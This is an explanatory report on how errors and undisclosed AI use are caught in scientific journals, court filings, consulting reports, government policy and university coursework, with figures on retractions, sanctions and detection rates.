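A blog that closed suddenly in 2013 provides a rough experiment. Paul Brookes, a biologist at the University of Rochester, had run it anonymously since July 2012 to publicise suspicious images that readers sent in. When legal threats forced him to shut it down, he had posted 274 papers and had checked another 223 in the same way but not posted them. Readers had also sent their allegations about both groups privately to journals, universities or funders.

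Brookes (2014), in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, compared papers whose data problems had been publicized online with papers whose problems had been kept private. By the end of 2013, journals had retracted or corrected 23% of the public papers (16 retractions and 47 corrections) and 3.1% of the private ones (two retractions and five corrections).

The gap between the public and private groups is somewhat smaller when counted by laboratory instead of by paper. Laboratories usually had several papers each, and a journal that corrects one may go on to correct the rest. Journals acted on at least one paper from 28 of the 75 laboratories in the public group (37%) and from 6 of the 62 in the private group (10%).

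Publicity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The private papers reached Brookes later, so journals had less time to deal with them. They were also almost three years older on average, which may have made the original data harder to find. Brookes could not confirm that every journal had received the private complaints. He thought it possible but unlikely that the private papers would catch up in time. He also ran the blog himself, so he was not a neutral judge of its effect. Still, journals acted about seven times as often on the public papers, and the flaws in the comparison would have to be very large to account for all of that.

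A newer study followed complaints made both publicly and privately. René Aquarius, whose group also analysed *Bioengineered*, had planned to review treatments for the brain injury that follows a type of stroke. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, but none works in patients, so the team began checking the images instead. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, found problems in 243 of 608 papers. They posted their findings on PubPeer under Aquarius's own name and also wrote to the journals or publishers.

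By July 2025, up to two years after the first reports, publishers had retracted 19 of the 243 papers and corrected 55. Seven more had an expression of concern, and five were labelled as under investigation. A few of these actions were unrelated to the team's reports. Nearly two thirds of the papers had no notice, although some of the complaints were recent. The team found new or uncorrected problems in nine of the 55 corrected papers, so a correction is not always a success for the challenger.

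Challenges made only on PubPeer had a much weaker record, at least in the site's early years. *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems*, by Wager and Veitch, covers all 344 comments on papers in *BMC Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* from October 2013 to the end of 2016, including 177 on research articles. Only 12 comments, on nine articles, raised a problem that might have required the journal to act. The editors had not seen any of these comments, but they generally knew of the problems from other sources and had issued three corrections and two expressions of concern.

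This seems to contradict Bishop, but Wager and Veitch looked at every comment posted about three prestigious medical journals, whereas Bishop started from papers that publishers had already withdrawn. Wager and Veitch also caution that comments on laboratory research, which are more common on PubPeer, may be different. More than half of the comments they read came from PubMed Commons, where users had to sign their names and tended to discuss methods. As for editors not seeing comments, Bishop estimates that one employee could read all new PubPeer posts in about 40 minutes a day.

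### Papers with chatbot text left in

The closest thing to a success rate for AI cases comes from Academ-AI, the online collection of papers with suspicious chatbot phrases. By late 2024, publishers had acted on 15 of the first 500 papers, or 3%. They retracted six, formally corrected five, and silently altered five, including one they later corrected formally. The collection has since grown to at least 768 papers, and publishers have still corrected very few of them.

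The six retractions include most of the famous cases, such as the *Physica Scripta* paper, the review with the rat and the article on lithium batteries. Another was a *PLOS ONE* study of blended learning whose reference list contained the phrase "regenerate response". The phrase led to a check of the whole list, which found that 18 of the 76 references did not exist. The journal retracted the study a month after publishing it.

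Editors do not always give AI as the reason. They named ChatGPT in four of the 11 formal notices, and one retraction notice refers only to "nonstandard phrases". *Radiology Case Reports* withdrew the case report containing the chatbot's apology about patient data, and said that the use of AI had broken its policy but was not the reason for the withdrawal. Only one of the five corrections brought the article into line with the journal's own policy. In another, the publisher of *Toxins* deleted the leftover phrase and explained in a separate notice that the authors had used ChatGPT to edit their English, but it never added a declaration to the article.

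When publishers acted, they acted quickly. The median time from publication to a formal notice was 104 days, compared with 22.1 months from complaint to first action in the Sato case. A chatbot phrase is much easier to confirm than fabricated data. But most of the papers were less than two years old when Academ-AI compiled its figures, so slow cases had not had time to finish, and the true median is probably longer.

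*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (2026) covers a broader set of 335 retracted journal articles about AI, found in a search in April 2025. These articles were not necessarily written with AI, and only two of the retraction notices list the authors' admitted use of AI in preparing the article as a reason. Compromised peer review was the most common reason. Of the articles whose type of issue was known, 82% had appeared in special issues, which fits the mass clean-ups at publishers such as Hindawi.

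Two notices out of 335 cannot show the full extent of AI use, because the notices are often vague. In 127 of the 335 cases, the publisher listed general concerns without saying which of them applied. These lists commonly included "incoherent, meaningless and/or irrelevant content", which could come from a chatbot, paraphrasing software or poor human writing. Notices are no more informative when the complaint was detailed. In the Sato case, the median retraction notice mentioned 9.5% of the concerns that Grey and colleagues had raised. The group told Retraction Watch that research into why papers are retracted may therefore be unreliable.

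Word counts suggest that AI use is more common in retracted papers than retraction notices indicate. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT* (2025) found at least one of 12 words that chatbots favour in the title or abstract of 262 of the 1,657 retracted papers from 2024 in the Scopus database (15.8%), compared with 8.1% of the other 2024 papers. The study presents this as a question for further research, since the same words appear in papers that a chatbot only polished or translated. Paper mills may also have adopted chatbots, in which case editors may have retracted the papers for fraud without considering who wrote the text.

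In August 2025 Vainker, the critic of the British Educational Research Association, published a blog post claiming that the guest editors of a special section in the association's journal were publishing AI-authored work. He also noted that one of them had apparently reviewed 1,788 papers in about 2,000 days. The journal has since retracted or begun to retract 19 articles, 17 of which had been submitted to that section. Vainker regards his challenge as successful, and it looks that way, but the timing alone doesn't show that his post started the investigation.

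### Success rates side by side

| Type of challenge | Source | Papers | Retracted | Other notice or correction | No visible action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly individual complaints about a discredited research group | Grey and colleagues | 292 | 39% | 5% | 56% | 3 to 10 years |
| One mass complaint about a group's clinical trials | The Scientist | 172 | 13% | 46% | 41% | About 5 years |
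| Suspicious images, reported to journals and on a blog | Brookes | 274 | 6% | 17% | 77% | Up to 18 months |
| Suspicious images, reported privately | Brookes | 223 | 1% | 2% | 97% | About a year |
| Suspicious images, reported to journals and on PubPeer | Aquarius and colleagues | 243 | 8% | 28% | 65% | Up to 2 years |
| Chatbot phrases left in the text | Academ-AI | 500 | 1% | 2% | 97% | Up to about 2 years |

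Unlike the other rows, the last row covers papers whether or not anyone reported them to the journal. The same is true of the 98.4% of papers without action in the *Lancet* audit. None of these studies follows a set of complaints about undisclosed AI use from the first email to the final decision.

The success rates in the other rows depend on which papers the challengers chose. Sleuths tend to concentrate on authors who already look guilty and on images with visible flaws, so their complaints should succeed more often than average. Journals had withdrawn 34.1% of the papers in Richardson and colleagues' network of shared images, and the rate for the Sato papers is close to that. The evidence against both groups was strong. A complaint that rests on a detector score alone would probably succeed much less often.

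A study that stops after 18 months counts every unfinished investigation as a failure, though some retractions take far longer. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) covers 46,087 retractions and finds that the typical delay between publication and retraction ranges from weeks at one publisher to years at another. The reasons for retraction vary just as widely. At ACM, which publishes computer science conferences, most retractions come from a single event. The success rate of challenges at one publisher is therefore a poor guide to the rate at another.

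### Why an unretracted paper may still be unsound

It is tempting to assume that a journal which leaves a paper alone has looked into the complaint and rejected it. Grey and colleagues could test this, because they kept their correspondence with the publishers. These are the 164 papers they had reported that still had no notice in April 2023:

| What had happened | Papers |
|---|---|
| No sign that the publisher had assessed the paper | 107 |
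| Publisher assessed it and found no grounds to act | 25 |
| Publisher had said in 2020 that it would retract, but had not | 11 |
| Journal's editors recommended retraction, but the publisher declined | 10 |
| Publisher assessed it but did not share the outcome | 10 |
| Journal planned a correction, then decided against it | 1 |

Publishers had told the complainants they were wrong in only 25 cases, about one in seven. Almost as many papers remained in print even though publishers or editors had wanted to retract them. Grey and colleagues acknowledge that publishers may have assessed some of the 107 papers without telling them. They are also the complainants, so they have an interest in showing that the system ignored them. But the categories come mostly from what the publishers wrote, and the 11 papers that remained in print after their publisher promised to retract them are hard to interpret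 as anything but a failure to act.

Some editors seem to have had little control over the outcome. Avenell and colleagues quote one who had approved a retraction but could not get the publisher to carry it out: "I have no power I guess in this matter." Another editor's case stalled with the publisher's lawyers, and the retraction took six years. The three researchers sent 535 emails about the papers by Sato and Iwamoto, and 35% received a reply. A less patient sleuth would have given up on many of these papers, and later readers would see no sign that anyone had complained.

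A university's decision to clear a paper is also weak evidence that it is sound. Universities assessed 84 of the papers and saw no need for the journals to act, but publishers retracted 58 of them. The universities mainly asked whether their employees had committed misconduct, while journals had to decide whether readers could rely on the results. A paper can be unreliable even if its author is innocent, for example when a chatbot invented its references.

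Some complaints are wrong, but nobody can count them because, as Brookes points out, journals seldom announce that they have investigated a paper and found nothing. The available figures are small. Publishers found no grounds to act on 25 of the 185 Sato and Iwamoto papers they assessed, or 14%. Aquarius and colleagues dropped seven of their 250 suspicions (2.8%) after hearing from authors or editors or looking again. Both groups were careful and experienced, so an anonymous commenter with an image-matching program may well be wrong more often.

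Journals could make the record clearer by publishing a note when they check a paper and find it sound. This would also help the authors, who otherwise remain under suspicion on PubPeer with no official answer to point to. Grey and colleagues suggest such notes, but found none for any of the 25 papers that publishers had told them were in order.

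## How are AI errors caught in court filings?

In a lawsuit, each client pays a lawyer to find weaknesses in the other side's filings, and a judge has to rule on the dispute. A journal can leave a complaint unanswered for years, partly because nobody's income depends on the answer. Court cases are also more direct evidence about AI than most of the research record, because they concern citations that chatbots invented.

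### Why the opposing lawyer looks

Lawyers in the United States support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. An opposing lawyer has to answer those arguments, which normally means looking up the decisions. If one doesn't exist, the opponent can ask the judge to strike the document, and sometimes to make the other side pay for the time spent exposing it.

In federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges penalize lawyers for unsupported legal claims. A lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. An opponent who believes this is untrue can ask for sanctions, but must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the document. A judge can also act alone by ordering the lawyer to "show cause", or explain why no penalty should follow. Any penalty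 must not exceed what is needed to deter similar conduct.

Most lawyers learned of the problem from *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers had used ChatGPT for research, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. On 22 June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to each judge whose name was on an invented opinion.

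Opponents now have a clearer financial reason to check. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, describes several cases in which the outcome depended partly on who noticed the errors:

| Case | Who noticed | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| *Support Community v. MPH* (California, 2025) | Opposing lawyer | Fees for the opponent; the offender could refile without the false cases but not replace them |
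| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California, 2025) | The court | $10,000 payable to the court, nothing to the opponent |
| *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners* (Arizona, 2026) | Opposing lawyer | Fees for the opponent |
| *Williams v. Honl* (Oregon, 2026) | Opposing lawyer | Just over $8,000 in fees for the opponent |
| *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* (New York, 2026) | Two of the defendants | No fees for a third defendant, who had not mentioned the false cases before the court stepped in |

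Barago, a practising lawyer, chose these cases to persuade other lawyers to check, so they are not a representative sample. In *Noland*, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, according to WisBlawg's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025). The opposing lawyers noticed none of them until the court raised the matter.

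Some judges now fault lawyers for not catching an opponent's invented cases. A Minneapolis court wrote that it "should not be left as the last line of defense" against invented cases, according to ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the magazine that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope. So far, the lawyers faulted have usually lost a fee award or a favourable ruling.

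Fee awards mostly repay opposing lawyers for the cost of checking, so they have more to gain from winning the case, and finding a false citation doesn't guarantee that. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who collects these cases, told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers who file such errors still win because they were right on the merits.

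### What Charlotin's database records

Charlotin's public database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out complaints that a court did not take up, so it cannot provide a success rate to compare with those for journals.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the list had reached 2,203 matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real source for something it does not support. The cases come from dozens of countries, but about two thirds are from the United States.

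Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October. Of these, 885 came from people representing themselves, 587 from lawyers, and the rest from experts, judges and others. Self-represented litigants have less to lose professionally and seldom have access to the commercial databases that make checking easy.

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the law firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms also make up most of the profession, so this does not show that their lawyers are more careless. Large firms make the same mistake. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, apologised to a bankruptcy court for AI errors that its opponents at Boies Schiller Flexner had pointed out.

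The database does not record who noticed an error. News coverage, such as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, suggests that the opponent often does and the judge sometimes does, but nobody has published reliable figures for how often each catches one. In one Delaware case, the court itself found the false authorities and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

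Only 158 of the 587 lawyer entries include a sum of money above one dollar. These sums, which cover both fines and the opponent's legal fees, have a median of $3,000, and the largest is $110,204.38, in an Oregon case. Other lawyers received a warning, had to take a course or lost the right to act in the case. A Colorado lawyer who had blamed an intern served a 90-day suspension, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months.

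A lawyer's response to an error can affect the punishment as much as the error itself. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the error sets a baseline punishment, which delay, concealment and blaming others often increase. A federal appeals court fined one lawyer $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

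### One case from filing to sanction

Flycatcher, a toy company, sued a group of online sellers for trademark infringement in December 2024. Two of the defendants, Affable Avenue and Top Experience, filed separate motions to dismiss on 20 June 2025. Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes what happened next in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

- **22 June 2025.** Joel MacMull, Top's lawyer, emailed Affable's lawyer a list of false citations. He asked him to withdraw the brief and tell the court by the next afternoon.
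- **23–24 June.** Affable's lawyer said that he had lost access to a legal database and could not verify some citations. He asked MacMull to check a new draft, then claimed, falsely, that he had already told the court.
- **26 June.** MacMull wrote to the judge. At least 13 cited cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words quoted from them.
- **11 July.** Affable's lawyer answered the judge's order to show cause a day late, in unusually ornate prose. He included a quotation from *Mata v. Avianca* that does not appear in that decision.
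- **8 August.** He submitted another brief. MacMull found a nonexistent case in it too.
- **22 August.** The judge questioned him under oath.
- **5 February 2026.** She struck Affable's filings and entered a default judgment against it, so the company lost without a decision on its arguments. She also allowed MacMull to apply for his fees.

Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. The lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly.

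The judge demanded an explanation less than two weeks after MacMull's letter, whereas journals typically took almost two years to act on the complaints about Sato and Iwamoto's papers. The judge could also make the filing's author answer questions under oath, which a journal editor cannot do. Affable's lawyer admitted only limited use of AI, but the judge inferred more extensive use from the invented cases, his inconsistent answers and abrupt changes in his writing style.

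MacMull's position was unusual because his client also wanted the case dismissed. He told Affable's lawyer that professional ethics would require him to report the errors. He may also have worried that a discredited brief would damage a similar motion of his own. The sanction fell mainly on Affable, which had not written the brief, and helped the toy company, whose lawyers had not reported the errors.

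### Have the penalties deterred anyone?

The number of cases has kept growing. Charlotin's database held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 1,455 a year later. *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court* (Langan, Foss and Wells, 2025) found about 13 federal cases in April 2024 and at least 147 by September 2025. By Vaquill's count, entries involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 465, more than twice the 2025 total.

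Rodriguez (2026) concludes in *Harboring No Hallucinations* that Rule 11 has failed to deter lawyers. In the cases Rodriguez studied, fines on individual lawyers ran from $250 to $7,500, which may be too little. In a hypothetical example, if checking a brief takes three hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, it costs $900, so a $3,000 fine justifies that expense only if the chance of being caught is above 30%. In a contested case, the chance of being caught citing a wholly invented decision is probably much higher than that, and the damage to the lawyer's reputation is a further reason to check. The incentive is weaker when the error is a misdescription of a real case, since an opponent has to read the case closely to notice.

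Rodriguez wants to remove the 21-day grace period for invented citations and the requirement, in some courts, that judges acting on their own initiative find bad faith before punishing lawyers. But fines can only influence lawyers who know they are taking a risk, and Pfefferkorn found many who had not understood that AI tools make things up.

The penalties may still have had some effect despite these figures. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private firms used generative AI at work. If use grew faster than errors, the error rate per AI-assisted brief may have fallen. Judges may also have become better at recognising the problem. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, notes that this counts only the errors somebody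 caught, and that the 40 million include lawsuits in which nobody used AI.

Better chatbots have not solved the problem either. The best recent models seldom invent references, but many people use free versions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models in free ChatGPT. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with early versions to 1.23% with a mid-2024 model, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

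### Can software do the checking?

Liu and colleagues at Princeton also built LePhantomCite, a test of whether AI can catch these errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 hand-checked, AI-written summaries of court decisions. There were five kinds of error: cases that do not exist, a case name attached to another case's reference, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a real case cited for something it does not say.

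GPT-5 found 58.2% of the planted errors when it worked from memory and 84.4% when it could search legal databases and the web. Even with searching, only 40.8% of its accusations were right. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, was more cautious. It found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its accusations were right.

Those precision figures would be lower in ordinary use, because about a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. Suppose that only ten of 1,000 citations in a set of real briefs are false. At the same error rates, Claude Code would flag about six of the ten, along with roughly 64 sound ones. A law clerk could then check 70 citations instead of 1,000, but would miss about four false ones.

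AI errors in court filings are hard to catch partly because many decisions, though public, are easy to find only in subscription databases, and free databases often lack official page numbers. In one test, GPT-5 caught 52.8% of wrong page numbers. The test also included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, failed to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Newer models may search better, but they cannot read a decision behind a paywall. In Canada, where a free database covers nearly all recent judgments, a tribunal could reasonably expect someone without a lawyer to look up a case.

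Software also often fails to recognise when no suitable authority is available. Demir gave models passages from court opinions and a choice of legal holdings. When Demir removed the right holding and offered "none of these" as an answer, six chatbot-type models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of cases. The most cautious model, which gives probabilities instead of text, picked a wrong holding in 30% of cases, but it also rejected the correct holding in about a quarter of the cases that had one.

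### What courts do not catch

An opposing lawyer looks for false law, not for AI authorship. If a chatbot writes a whole brief and every citation is correct, nobody has a reason to challenge it, and in most courts the lawyer has broken no rule. Failla wrote that she did not object to using AI for legal research and writing, only to the failure to verify its output. Even in the cases that courts catch, AI use is often inferred from the error. Of the 587 American lawyer entries in Charlotin's database, 466 list the tool as "implied" or "unidentified". The inference is usually reasonable, since invented cases were rare before chatbots.

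Some judges have issued standing orders that require lawyers to disclose AI use or certify that they have checked the results. These orders remind honest lawyers of the requirement and give judges an extra ground for punishing dishonest ones. They do not help identify a lawyer who does not disclose AI use and cites real cases. Pfefferkorn notes that false citations have continued despite the orders, and expects some lawyers to sign a certificate and file a flawed brief anyway. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a general certification rule but declined to adopt it.

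More recent rules focus on accuracy. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to certify that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Texas and the State Bar of California have proposed similar duties. Opponents can check whether the cited cases exist, but not whether the filer used AI.

All of this depends on an opponent who checks. Peter Henderson, one of the Princeton researchers, said in Ars Technica's *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that probably few false citations go unnoticed, because the adversarial process generally exposes them. It is less likely to do so when the other side has no lawyer, or doesn't respond and loses by default.

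Invented cases can go unnoticed even when both sides have lawyers. In a California dispute over visits to a pet dog, one lawyer cited two invented cases in a letter. The other lawyer missed them and copied them into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals court agreed that relying on fake cases was an error, but held that the other lawyer's client had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

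Judges also issue rulings with AI errors, and then the parties may be the only check. Langan and colleagues describe two federal rulings from 2025 that the courts withdrew and replaced because a law clerk had apparently misused AI. In both cases, the defendants' lawyers had pointed out the errors.

For cases without an opponent, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that courts automatically screen documents at filing. Los Angeles County has begun a related experiment with Stanford that uses AI to look for defects in default judgments.

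## How is undisclosed AI use caught in consulting, universities and the press?

Unlike a lawsuit, a consulting report, student essay or magazine feature usually has no opponent who gains by finding mistakes. Exposure depends instead on a reader who happens to know the subject, a teacher, or an editor who distrusts a pitch. The cases below concern AI, except those involving some German volunteers who looked for plagiarism.

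### An academic reads Deloitte's report

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired Deloitte, a "Big Four" accounting and consulting firm, for about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report for the Australian government cited a book he had never heard of by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford, on a subject outside her field. According to the Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025), he concluded at once that the book was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors in the report, including an invented quotation from a federal judge. He thought this mattered more than "academics'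 egos", because the government was relying on the report to assess whether its system complied with the law.

Rudge had no power over Deloitte, so he went to the press. On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of doubtful references. A deputy secretary forwarded it to Deloitte that afternoon and asked for an answer by the end of the day, according to correspondence the department later released. On 8 September she asked for the last instalment of the fee back, because the department had agreed to pay it for a report of professional quality.

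Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. In a letter, its chief executive apologised and accepted that the firm had not followed its own review procedures (Deloitte, 2025). Deloitte had won contracts worth nearly A$25 million from the department since 2021, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). The refund was about 0.4% of that total. The department would not say whether it would hire the firm again.

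The released letters also show what the AI did, which no outsider could have worked out. On 2 September, Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance that its staff had used chatbots at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the draft citations. Staff checked the output but missed some of the errors.

Deloitte did not say publicly whether AI had caused the errors. The corrected report, published on 3 October, disclosed a different use of AI. Deloitte had used it to analyse the system's code, with the department's advance approval. Rudge read this as a confession that an AI had done the core analysis and said nobody could trust the recommendations. He was right that AI had caused the false references, but this happened during formatting. The department says the substance of the review stands.

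Deloitte told the finance officials that it had explained the cause of the errors to its client, the department, but the deputy secretary replied that nobody had told her staff that AI was responsible. The finance officials learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025) describes similar allegations a month later about a Deloitte report for a Canadian province.

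### Reports that no client paid for

Consulting firms also publish free reports to attract customers. No client commissions these, so there is no one to ask for a refund. In October 2025 KPMG published one on how companies use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The detection company GPTZero found the report with an automated search.

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* classifies five of the 45 citations as accurate, 28 as distorted versions of real sources, and 12 as too vague to trace. These counts are debatable because consulting firms cite sources in a short form without links, and GPTZero counted a paraphrased title as a sign of AI, though a careless human editor might also produce one.

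The case studies are stronger evidence. One described a Japanese railway company using AI agents, but the cited press release dates from 2019, years before such products were on sale, and doesn't mention AI. A claim about health services in Manchester relied on an announcement about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer.

The *Financial Times* then asked the organisations about KPMG's claims. The bank UBS called the description of its AI agents "factually incorrect" and said it would ask for the claims to be removed. Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also disputed what KPMG had written about them. KPMG removed the report from some of its websites and said it was investigating, according to the newspaper's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. The report had been online for about eight months, and trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated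 its findings.

KPMG did not say that an AI had written the report, so that remains an inference, though a good one. Its competitors have had similar trouble. EY retracted a study in May 2026 after GPTZero found false footnotes. In July GPTZero reported invented sources in PwC's Middle East reports, including one link that ended in "chatgpt.com" (Constantin, 2026, *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*). In November Accenture was accused of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

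### A national AI policy with invented sources

South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI on 10 April 2026 and gave the public two months to comment. Two weeks later the news site News24 reported that some of the academic sources it cited did not exist. Techdirt credits Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database of court cases, with flagging the false citations using his own software. News24 and Charlotin may have found them independently. A civil rights group counted at least six invented sources among the 67 in the bibliography, according to Scroll.in.

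The department first said that the problem did not affect the substance of the policy, African Insider reported. But on 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft and said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). By 1 May the department had suspended two officials while it investigated (Moyo, *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*, 2026).

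Journalists had no formal power over Malatsi, but as the minister responsible for AI he could hardly defend an AI policy that cited sources a chatbot had apparently made up. Whitehead (2026) reports in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* that Malatsi later admitted nobody had examined the bibliography, and that the new draft has been delayed until March 2027.

Scroll.in calls South Africa's withdrawal the first by any government over AI errors. Other governments have kept documents with faulty references. Outside researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, which issued a revised version that corrected some of the links, according to CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. In May 2025 the White House press secretary blamed formatting issues for false references in a health report.

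### Teachers who suspect but cannot prove

Teachers are better placed than Rudge or News24 to catch undisclosed AI use. They want marks to be fair, they read the work closely, and they can start a misconduct case that the university must hear. But they struggle to notice AI writing and then to prove it.

In 2023 Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading tested their own university's markers without telling them. They invented 33 psychology students and submitted unedited answers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to take-home exams in five modules. The markers raised concerns about two of the 33 and mentioned AI in only one case, so 94% went undetected. The AI's grades averaged about half a degree class higher than real students' grades, although the students did better in the final-year module. The study appeared in *PLOS ONE* in June 2024. Models have improved since the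 test, but markers have also read far more chatbot prose.

Experience with chatbots seems to help people recognise AI-generated text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used chatbots for writing to judge whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was AI-generated. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one article, while people who seldom used chatbots did little better than guessing. However, the five were judging whole articles, without a university marker's workload and deadlines. A judgement based on experience is also hard for a student to answer and for a committee to check.

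Confirmed cases are rising but still few. The *Guardian* asked British universities for their records and reported in June 2025 that 131 of them had confirmed almost 7,000 cases of AI cheating in 2023–24. That was 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. More than a quarter of the universities did not yet record AI cases separately, so the true number was higher.

In a survey published in February 2025 by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, 18% of undergraduates said they had put AI-generated text directly into their work. Some presumably had permission. If half of the 18% had broken the rules, that would be 90 per 1,000 undergraduates, and universities would have confirmed roughly one case in 18. This is only a rough guide, because the survey and the figure for confirmed cases come from different years.

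### Students who did nothing wrong

Teachers also accuse innocent students. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 allegations of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them over AI, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025. The university said the figures were overstated, but also that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared, with results missing from her transcript while she applied for jobs. The university had by then stopped using Turnitin's AI detector.

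A quarter is a large share, but dismissing a case doesn't mean the student was innocent, since a university may also drop a case when the teacher was right but it can't prove it. Students who used AI only to correct their English, which some universities allow, are probably the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

Students can appeal within the university. In England and Wales they can then take the dispute for free to an independent adjudicator, who can recommend that the university reconsider. Some students go to court instead, where evidence other than the detector's result matters a great deal. In November 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to order a high school to undo a pupil's punishment. The pupil's history project cited books that did not exist, and its version history showed about 52 minutes of work, while classmates had spent seven to nine hours.

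In early 2026 a New York judge ruled the other way and ordered Adelphi University to clear the record of a first-year student it had punished over an essay that Turnitin's detector had flagged. Two rulings in different courts can't establish a rule, but the Massachusetts school could point to facts that the pupil had to explain.

### Germany's plagiarism hunters

Coursework stays between student and teacher, so outsiders cannot check it. But German universities require doctoral candidates to publish their theses, and in 2011, long before chatbots, strangers began searching politicians' theses for copied text.

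Andreas Fischer-Lescano, a law professor in Bremen, found copied passages in the doctoral thesis of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, then Germany's defence minister, while preparing a review of it. A newspaper reported this on 16 February 2011. Volunteers then set up a public wiki, GuttenPlag, where anyone could post a passage from the thesis beside its source. They found copied text on more than 90% of the pages. The University of Bayreuth revoked the doctorate within a week of the newspaper report, and Guttenberg resigned on 1 March.

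A successor, VroniPlag Wiki, documented plagiarism in about 200 theses. Press coverage focused on politicians, and critics suspected political motives, but most of the theses were by people unknown to the public, many of them medical doctors.

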